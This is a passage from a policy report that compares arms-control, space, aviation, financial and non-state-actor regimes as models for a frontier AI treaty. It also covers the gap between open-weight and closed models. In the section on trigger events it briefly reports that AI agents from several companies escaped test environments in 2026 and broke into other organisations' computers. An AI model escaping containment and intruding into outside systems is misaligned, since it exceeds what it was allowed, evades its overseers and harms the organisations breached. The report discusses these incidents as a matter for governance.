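Here *p* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and *d* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the maximum value of keeping the deal for the state tempted to cheat, *G* is that state's gain from getting the weapon, and *k* is its cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

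Suppose *p* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The deal can hold if the rival has at least a 22% chance of detecting an attempt. If the weapon is twice as valuable, the required chance rises to 67%. Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but a state will refuse them if their findings would weaken it too much.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships but not armies or air forces, partly because an aircraft factory could switch quickly between civilian and military production. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain resisted inspection partly because it did not want France to see how few weapons it had in stock.

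After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had abandoned its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Iraqi office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so a thorough inspection of the office would have revealed how he was guarded. Iraq obstructed inspectors, the United States took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and it invaded in 2003. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

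Better technology can ease the conflict. Satellites let the superpowers count missile silos, which made the 1972 limits on missiles possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American officials found a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The theory fits the naval treaty and the test ban very well, but it explains the landmine ban less well. Its members mostly report on themselves, and many had little reason to cheat. Monitoring is most important when what is banned is valuable, as frontier AI clearly is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points to the further difficulty that states want to limit military technology without losing its civilian benefits.

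Daley expects improvements in monitoring AI to create new problems. Better software could find more violations in a data centre's records, but it could also infer more of the company's secrets from them. Hiding more of the records would protect the secrets but leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty could use that doubt to demand more access.

### Easy promises and missing inspectors

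States obey most of the treaties they sign, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. They argue that governments choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, much as a school orchestra makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces.

Some scholars use "depth" to mean the difference a treaty makes to behaviour, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments. In their example, two countries have tariffs of 100%. A threat to suspend cooperation for two rounds can enforce a 5% cut, but even a threat to end cooperation permanently can enforce a cut of only about 37%.

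The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the superpowers, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The much deeper naval treaty had more violations. They mention two American aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit and a Japanese cruiser 20% heavier than announced. They also wrongly include the battleship *Yamato*, which Japan began building after the treaty had ended.

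They are less convincing on ozone, where they cite economists who found that producers were already willing to make the cuts in the Montreal Protocol. That may be true of the original promise to halve CFC use, but it does not show that China and India would have phased out CFCs without the fund and the trade limits. The argument applies better to the accident treaties of 1986, whose duties were so modest that we can infer little from compliance with them about whether governments would obey a burdensome limit on AI.

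In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by level of oversight. In the strictest group, an independent body can check compliance. In the second, states report on themselves, and in the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

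They did this work during a two-day research event in April 2026, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The result is a useful rough count, not a measure of how well arms control works. It counts minor and major agreements equally, and some agreements, such as those setting up hotlines, hardly need inspectors. A heading in the article also describes the figure as 40% of all regulated weapons, which is a different claim.

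Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The count for the 2000s looks too low, because the 2006 treaty making Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept IAEA inspections. Still, the peak came as the Cold War ended, which suggests that better relations between rivals did more to bring about inspections than any disaster did.

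Fewer inspections can also be a sign of trust. Wasil and colleagues note that the START I treaty let American and Soviet inspectors watch certain missile factories around the clock. New START dropped the constant monitoring, possibly because it was expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then.

### Has AI had its trigger event?

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, sees this as a clear warning in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* He wants governments to start controlling AI now, the way they control nuclear technology. He points out that Anthropic found its own cases only when it checked its logs after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in.

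Governments became more active after the break-ins. The Security Council meeting, the Finnish and Norwegian call and the US–China incident channel all came in September. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was also among the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that month. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI, so the break-ins cannot explain all of this activity.

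None of it produced a binding rule. By early December, more than four months after the first disclosures, neither the United States nor China had proposed a treaty on frontier AI. In the same amount of time after Chernobyl, experts had finished drafting two treaties.

The lack of serious harm, which the article in Minval emphasises, probably explains why the break-ins led to no treaty limiting AI development. But a shock can change policy without killing many people. The missile crisis ended without a nuclear explosion and still led to the hotline, because both leaders had personally faced the possibility of nuclear war.

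The AI break-ins do not seem to have frightened leaders in the same way. The known victims include an American AI platform and an Australian government database, so Beijing could treat the problem as one for American companies. The incidents therefore did not harm the major powers equally, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider very important. They were serious enough to support easy measures such as incident reporting, but not to make either country give up an advantage.

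### Writing treaties before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties now. Countries would agree on a treaty's scope, language and main duties, and on which risks they consider unacceptable ("red lines"). They would leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and who pays, until later. The text would be modular, so governments could use the parts that fitted a particular crisis.

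The main example offered for drafting early is the 2016 Kigali amendment on HFCs. The United States had led work on a full draft years before enough countries were ready to accept it. This supports drafting early, but the countries did not need a disaster to bring them together. The amendment also had the great advantage of adding chemicals to a treaty that already had members, a fund and a way to count emissions, and AI has no similar treaty.

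A draft that postponed the hardest questions would be easier to write but less useful in a crisis, as the unfinished pandemic treaty shows. A prepared AI treaty that left out inspections would probably have the same problem. The drafters should at least write competing versions of the difficult clauses and test them in trial inspections.

Who drafts the text also matters. Experts from both superpowers helped write the guidelines behind the 1986 accident treaties. A text written only by Finland, Norway and their partners could clarify the choices, but the United States and China would have less reason to adopt it. Joint technical work on definitions, incident reports and contact points would be easier to start and more likely to end up in a final treaty.

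Rules made in haste can leave out important dangers, as the 1986 notification treaty left out nuclear weapons. They can also exclude the people they affect from the negotiations. After the financial crisis, richer countries wrote most of the new banking rules, and many poorer countries that had suffered from the crisis had little say.

But drafting early can also go wrong. As Lamberth and Scharre recount, governments in 1907 banned the bombing of "undefended" cities from the air. They did not foresee how poorly any city could defend itself against bombers. Other rules required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking merchant ships, which left the submarines exposed to attack. Diplomats wrote the 1907 rule in peacetime, so they went wrong by misjudging the technology rather than by rushing.

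An AI treaty prepared in advance could also become outdated, especially if it set a fixed compute limit. The ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem because it prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power. An AI treaty could use a similar rule for some harmful uses, but a single intended use cannot be inferred from a general-purpose model's capabilities. Limits on training would still need regular revision. Governments that had to adopt such limits in an emergency could have them expire after a year or two unless the parties voted to renew them.

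## How treaties between states bind private companies

Only governments would be parties to a treaty on frontier AI, but the treaty would have to change what companies do. Some older treaties make each government responsible for its companies' conduct. Others set out in advance who pays for damage, or have governments license private products to a shared standard.

### Space companies and their governments

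In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to allow only governments to operate in space. The United States wanted to allow companies too, because American companies were already planning private communications satellites, according to ASIL's *The Next Fifty Years of the Outer Space Treaty*. Their compromise, which The Space Review calls ingenious, became Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. It allows companies to operate in space but makes their governments internationally responsible for what the companies do there.

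Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a government can't excuse a breach on the grounds that a private firm committed it. This goes further than the usual rule, under which a state does not answer for a company's conduct just because the company is based on its territory. Article VI, reproduced in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so a government has to keep supervising a company after licensing it.

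Supervision can still fail. In December 2017 the US communications regulator refused to license four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway the next month on an Indian rocket. The regulator found out afterwards, and Swarm paid $900,000 to settle the case.

American lawyers also disagree about what Article VI does inside the United States. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that the article binds the government but not companies, so an agency cannot use the treaty to block a private mission unless Congress has given it that power. An AI treaty with similar wording could leave the United States responsible for developers that no American agency had clear authority to stop.

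The article would nevertheless be a useful model. If an AI treaty copied it, the United States would have to answer to Australia for the OpenAI agent that got into the Australian health statistics database, even though no American official ordered the intrusion. The drafters would have to define the "appropriate" state more carefully, because a developer may have its headquarters in California and train its models in a data centre in another country. They could make both governments responsible.

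### Who pays for the damage

The rules on damage from space objects work similarly. The United States proposed a liability treaty in June 1962, according to SSI, and one entered into force ten years later. It makes liable the state that launches an object, any state that pays for the launch, and the state from whose territory or launch site the object is launched. The victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them.

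In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Treaties on nuclear power and oil tankers make the plant operator or shipowner pay for damage, rather than the government.

| | Who pays | Must the victim prove fault? | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
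| Space objects (1972) | launching states | only for damage in space | no |
| Nuclear power (1963) | plant operator | no | yes |
| Oil tankers (1969) | shipowner | no | yes, for larger cargoes |

In return, the nuclear and oil treaties normally cap what a company owes, and the nuclear treaty also protects the operator's suppliers from claims. But such treaties only help victims if the countries involved have joined. The Soviet Union had not joined the nuclear treaty by the time of the Chernobyl disaster, and it paid other countries no compensation.

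A liability treaty for AI could make the company running a model pay for break-ins by its agents, even if no one proved the company was careless. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to check the company's controls. The victim would still have to prove which company's model was responsible, and an open-weight model may have no identifiable operator except the person who downloaded it. Liability also protects poorly against the worst outcomes, because no company or insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

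### Five weeks in Chicago

Aviation treaties are meant to prevent the damage. On 1 November 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to write rules for postwar civil aviation. The Soviet Union did not attend. The United States had most of the world's transport aircraft and wanted "freedom in the air", while Britain feared an American monopoly and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares.

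The delegates never resolved that dispute. Regroup Playbook describes how their subcommittees meanwhile agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences. "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather," the American delegate Fiorello La Guardia told reporters. The conference adopted the Convention on International Civil Aviation on 7 December and left most commercial rights to deals between pairs of countries. Britain and the United States signed one in Bermuda in 1946. The convention entered into force in April 1947 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

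ICAO sets standards but does not certify aircraft. Suppose the Brazilian company Embraer sells a new type of airliner to a Polish airline:

1. Brazil's aviation authority checks the design against its own rules, which should meet ICAO's minimum standards, and certifies it.
2. The EU's aviation agency reviews the Brazilian work and approves the design for Europe. An agreement with Brazil lets it rely on many of the tests already done.
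3. Poland registers the airline's aircraft and certifies that each one is fit to fly.
4. When one of them flies to London, Britain must accept the Polish certificate, as long as Poland's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can update its standards without asking every country to ratify the change. Two thirds of its council can adopt a new standard, which takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A government that can't comply has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ, so other countries know what they are accepting.

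Since 1999, ICAO has also audited governments to see whether they supervise their airlines properly. In 2015 it found serious weaknesses in Thailand's licensing of airlines and published a warning. ICAO could not fine anyone, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand set up a new regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The audit worked largely because Thai airlines needed other countries' permission to land.

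### The Boeing 737 MAX

The system depends heavily on the first regulator in the chain. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification work on its behalf. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but some of the officials responsible for assessing it did not know. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

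Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's approval, so its mistakes also affected other countries that flew the aircraft. But those regulators could still close their own airspace. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March. European officials later insisted on their own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the Americans did.

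Some delegation is hard to avoid, since nobody knows an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. In 2020 Congress kept the practice but gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf. An AI treaty could likewise let countries accept each other's model tests, but each country should keep the right to repeat a test and to suspend a model without waiting for the model's home regulator to act.

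### An ICAO for AI

Regroup Playbook proposes using the Chicago split for AI. One set of talks would cover shared safety standards, while smaller groups of countries would handle export controls and access to compute. The newsletter also recommends copying aviation's approach to accidents, in which investigators look for causes rather than blame, and companies can report honest mistakes without fear that the reports will be used against them in court.

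Protected reporting could work alongside liability. American law keeps official accident investigators' reports out of damages cases, but victims can still sue using other evidence. Developers that feared lawsuits after the 2026 break-ins might be more open under such a rule.

The split between safety and commerce would be harder to copy for AI, because leaving compute to separate deals would remove one of the easiest things for a safety body to check. Airlines need permission to land abroad, but a company can train a model and use it internally without any other government's consent. Aviation regulators also had decades of crashes to learn from, while AI auditors still lack an agreed standard to test against. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy the aviation and shipping bodies.

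### Can governments supervise frontier developers?

In some ways, frontier developers are easier to regulate than airlines or chemical companies. There are only a few of them, mostly in the United States and China, and they need huge data centres, which require building permits and grid connections. A government could make a data centre's licence depend on how the company uses the centre.

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models were offline worldwide for 18 days. The government can therefore stop an American developer, but it lacks an established procedure for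 less drastic steps, such as requiring a particular test or a delay.

The bigger difficulty is knowing when to act. Developers know much more than regulators about their unreleased models, as Boeing did about its software. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers may give the US government early access, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should evaluate.

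Governments also depend on the companies they would have to regulate, and a government that wants fewer limits on its own use of AI may not supervise those companies strictly. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop those limits, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, as former White House adviser Dean Ball explains in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. A presidential memorandum in June then ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

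Developers can also influence the rules directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the industry helped spread the idea of a race with China, which has made cooperation harder. Spreading this idea matters more than the shipbuilders' lobbying did in 1927, because it gives officials a national security reason to do what some companies want anyway.

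Governments could supervise these companies if they wanted to. They would need to hire people who can check the companies' claims, and they should keep the regulator separate from the agencies that buy AI.

### The White House accord

For now, the United States relies mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised to:

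- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company that hires its own auditor could choose a lenient one.

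The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to IANS. They could therefore write the rules that their auditors apply.

The accord does not give other countries a right to see the auditors' findings. But it says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the United States would have a domestic system that a treaty could build on, much as the Chicago Convention relies on national aviation regulators.

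### A blacklist for badly regulated AI

In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed creating an international body without waiting for a treaty. The main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF reviews how well governments regulate banks, rather than inspecting the banks itself. It puts countries with serious failings on a public "grey list" or "black list". Banks then check customers from those countries more closely or stop dealing with them, because a mistake can cost billions of dollars in fines. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

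Trager's AI body would work much the same way. Its members would agree on standards and write them into national law. They could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The body would list the countries that fell short, and members could refuse to buy their AI or to sell them chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing.

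Companies that rent out compute would report suspicious activity, as banks do, according to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary. If every member required this, providers would have less reason to fear losing customers by complying. The United States and China would get permanent seats in a core group that decided by consensus, but would have to follow the same rules as everyone else.

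The proposal's main advantage is speed, because governments could set up the body within months and change its standards without ratification, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager co-wrote, had already named FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization as models of bodies that monitor governments rather than companies.

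FATF has been very good at getting countries to pass laws, but its results are less encouraging. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. Trager argues that the AI body could check adoption easily by reading a country's laws. FATF used to focus on laws too, but in 2013 it started assessing whether they worked in practice. An AI body would have to do the same, which would require evidence from inside the companies.

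Reports from compute providers would supply only some of the information needed. Banks handle other people's money, but some frontier developers, such as Google, own their data centres and would be reporting on themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the weak point of the FATF model, because no intermediary sees what happens on a company's own chips.

The consensus rule is the most serious flaw. FATF has never put the United States on either list, although its 2016 review gave the country the lowest rating for identifying the real owners of companies. In Trager's core group, the United States or China could block its own listing. The body would then put pressure on smaller countries but have little influence over the two that matter most. Excluding the country under review from the vote would fix this, but might keep the United States and China from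 joining.

Trager accepts that the body could not match nuclear inspections or stop secret government projects, and sees it as a foundation for stricter measures. Even so, the body would be worth having, especially for common tests and incident reports, but it would not replace an agreement between the United States and China on limits.

### Market access without the United States or China

Trager thinks the body would be useful even if neither country joined at first, because their companies would want to sell to its members. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a similar case, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to admit only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits. They hope to have a common plan ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

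The oil tanker treaty is a good precedent. Its members must demand proof of insurance from any large tanker entering their ports, including ships from countries that have not joined. A shipowner therefore has to follow the rule to use those ports.

A shared entry rule for AI would first require countries to make their laws compatible. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that some laws forbid certain conduct, while a few forbid models with certain capabilities. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only outright bans, whereas others permit some systems on conditions. Reporting duties also differ in who receives reports, what triggers them, how soon they are due and what happens if a company fails to report. A developer could satisfy one country's test and still lack the evidence another requires.

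Refusing a model would also hurt buyers. A tanker turned away from one port is easy to replace, but businesses that lose access to the best AI models may fall behind foreign competitors. Governments could therefore credibly demand a few weeks of testing, since developers would lose less from the delay than from losing the market. A demand to stop developing stronger models is much less likely to work, because a company might give up those customers instead. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly concludes that middle powers can draft standards and bring rivals together but cannot enforce a pause.

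### Should companies help write the treaty?

Company heads already have unusual access to governments. AI executives joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Évian in June 2026. In July the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Tanner and colleagues.

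Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common tests, ways for states to verify each other's commitments and a system for reporting incidents (Zee News, *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*). The ban would cost Anthropic almost nothing, but mandatory tests for loss of control could delay its products.

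The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that governments should not accept companies' claims that they are trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman partly agreed, saying that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again.

The case for letting companies negotiate is that they understand the technology and would have to carry out the rules. The International Labour Organization offers a precedent. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all four can vote on new labour treaties. But employers there face workers with equal voting power. AI companies have no such counterpart, and a vote would let them weaken rules meant to protect people who have no part in the negotiations.

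Others want governments to limit companies' influence on the rules. Parties to WHO's tobacco treaty must protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* objects that an oversight body run by AI companies would let those who profit from the products decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) reports a related suspicion that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors.

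The companies' own proposals vary a lot in this respect. Görgen describes Amodei's plan for an FAA-like regulator that could block a model's release and fine its developer. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, preferred an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under a government regulator. Amodei's plan is a safer starting point for a treaty because it would leave the final decision with the state.

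Excluding companies entirely would be a mistake, though. Tobacco regulators don't need the industry's help to identify safe uses of cigarettes, because there are none, but inspectors of frontier AI would need developers to explain their systems and take part in trials. The chemical industry's advice helped make inspections of private plants workable, and DuPont's support helped the ozone treaty. Companies also need governments to make some decisions for them. The Tribune article raises the possibility that an agreement among developers to slow down would break American competition law. A legal requirement to slow down would largely remove that risk.

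Companies should therefore advise governments, which should negotiate and decide the rules. Negotiators could publish the companies' submissions, require advisers to disclose who pays them, and fund independent experts to check technical claims. Once governments had set the duties, an international body could still sign contracts with individual developers, as WHO does with influenza vaccine makers, to settle practical details such as how evaluators get access to a model.

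## Groups and individuals that no government supervises

A government can license a frontier developer, because it knows who runs the company and where, but not a rebel army, a smuggling ring or someone who has downloaded a model at home. Each of these needs a different approach. Armed groups usually have leaders and often hold territory, so outsiders can negotiate with them. Criminals and terrorists hide, so governments rely on policing and on keeping dangerous materials away from them. Most people who download software mean no harm, but nobody has a list of them or can tell which few are dangerous until they act.

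### The Khan network

In October 2003 Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found thousands of parts for uranium centrifuges bound for Libya. A Malaysian factory had made them for a supply network run by A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. The network had also sold equipment to Iran and North Korea. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan said he had acted without the government's approval, but many people outside Pakistan doubt this.

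The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states, but Khan worked through private firms and middlemen in several countries. A Malaysian company that supplied parts said it had not known what they were for, and Malaysia had no comprehensive law controlling such exports.

The UN's response began a few weeks before the seizure, in September 2003, when President George W. Bush proposed a resolution on private traffic in these weapons to the General Assembly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five permanent members of the Security Council then debated an American draft for months. Khan's exposure during those months made it much harder to argue that the danger was imaginary.

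### What every state has to do

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, about seven months after Bush's speech. It used its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) sets three main duties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons:

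- States may not support non-state actors that try to get or use these weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws against anyone who makes, acquires, moves or uses them, or who finances or assists such activity.
- They must guard and keep track of related materials, and control their borders and exports.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) point out that this definition covers ordinary companies as well as terrorists.

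Many governments disliked that the fifteen members of the Security Council had written a general law for all other states. The Council had done this only once before, in its resolution on terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. India complained that the Council was both defining the rules and checking compliance, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, worried that Chapter VII might be used to justify force. Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new decision. Some speakers preferred a treaty, though governments also recognised that negotiating one could take years.

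The Security Council held an unusual open meeting on the draft of Resolution 1540, at which more than 30 non-members commented, but it made only a few changes afterwards. The permanent members had little reason to object, because the resolution restricted terrorists and smugglers but not their own arsenals. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the text became narrower until all five could accept it. Norway argued that destroying existing stockpiles would be the best guarantee against theft, but the resolution mentions disarmament only in its preamble.

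### Two decades of implementation

Nearly every UN member has sent the Council at least one report on its laws. Malaysia, where the centrifuge parts came from, passed a law on trade in sensitive goods in 2010. The Council set up the 1540 Committee to monitor implementation for no more than two years, then kept extending its mandate, most recently until 2032. In November 2025 the committee reported significant progress but called full implementation "a long-term task".

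It is hard to tell how much trafficking Resolution 1540 has stopped. It requires states to adopt "appropriate effective" laws without defining the phrase, and the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* record what measures each state has taken, but not whether it complies. A state can therefore have the right laws but too few customs officers to enforce them.

Laws also fail where a government has lost control. International investigators found that Islamic State used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Syria was legally obliged to prevent this, but its government did not control the area.

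### Promises from armed groups

Armed groups can't join the Mine Ban Treaty, even when they hold territory and want to follow its rules. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has offered them a substitute since 2000. Its *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* explains that groups sign their own public pledge because treaties are generally open only to states.

An armed group that signs Geneva Call's mine pledge agrees to a complete ban on using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, to give its fighters the necessary orders, and to let Geneva Call check compliance. Under the text published by Geneva Call (2023), a just cause cannot excuse inhumane methods. Local authorities in Geneva countersign each pledge and keep the document, but the only way to punish a group that breaks its pledge is to publicise the violation.

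By January 2019, Geneva Call had approached more than 120 armed groups and local authorities, and more than 60 had signed at least one pledge. Roughly 50 groups had signed the pledge on mines. Other pledges covered protecting children and preventing sexual violence. In November 2014, 36 groups sent representatives to Geneva to review how they were carrying out their promises, according to Geneva Call's *Summary Report*.

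Most armed groups that signed the landmine pledge seem to have kept it. Bongard's *Engaging Armed NSAs in a Landmine Ban* found that from 2000 to 2007 signatories had mostly stopped using mines and nearly all had cooperated with monitoring. Bongard and Somer's *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (2011) also concluded that the pledge can improve compliance with at least some rules. But Bongard worked for Geneva Call, which collected much of the evidence.

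The destruction of stockpiles is easier to confirm. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, had destroyed 20,493 mines by January 2019. It was observing a ceasefire at the time, so it gave up less than a group at war would have. Geneva Call, citing *Landmine Monitor*, acknowledged that armed groups in ten countries were still using mines in about 2016.

The pledges can also influence governments, which often refuse to give up a weapon that their opponents keep. The main rebel movement in southern Sudan signed a pledge in 2001, and the Sudanese government ratified the Mine Ban Treaty two years later.

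### How quickly open-weight models catch up

The people who download open-weight models are much harder to reach than armed groups. How much this matters depends on how capable those models are. Several researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

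| | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | mid-2026 | cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

All of these models are Chinese except Amazon's. The figures don't show a steady trend. AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so on its tests open-weight models were catching up. But *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

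Anyone with a copy of a model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same Chinese series, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That rules out most individuals, although a criminal group could rent or buy the hardware. But the hardware needed for a given level of capability falls quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

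The price of using AI is falling too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. A 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. At the average rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs. Their figures also exclude training costs, but the cost of use matters more to someone who already has the weights.

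### Why a treaty has to apply before release

A government can enforce a rule on large training runs because these runs need data centres that officials can find. It can also enforce a rule on release, because a known company has to decide to publish the weights. Officials could require the company to test the model first, including a version with its safeguards removed, and could prosecute its managers if they published the weights in breach of the rule.

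Once a model's weights are released, governments no longer have a single company to regulate. AISI explains that users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. A ban on possession would have some effect, because large businesses would obey it and the state could prosecute anyone caught with a copy, but it would mostly take the model away from law-abiding users.

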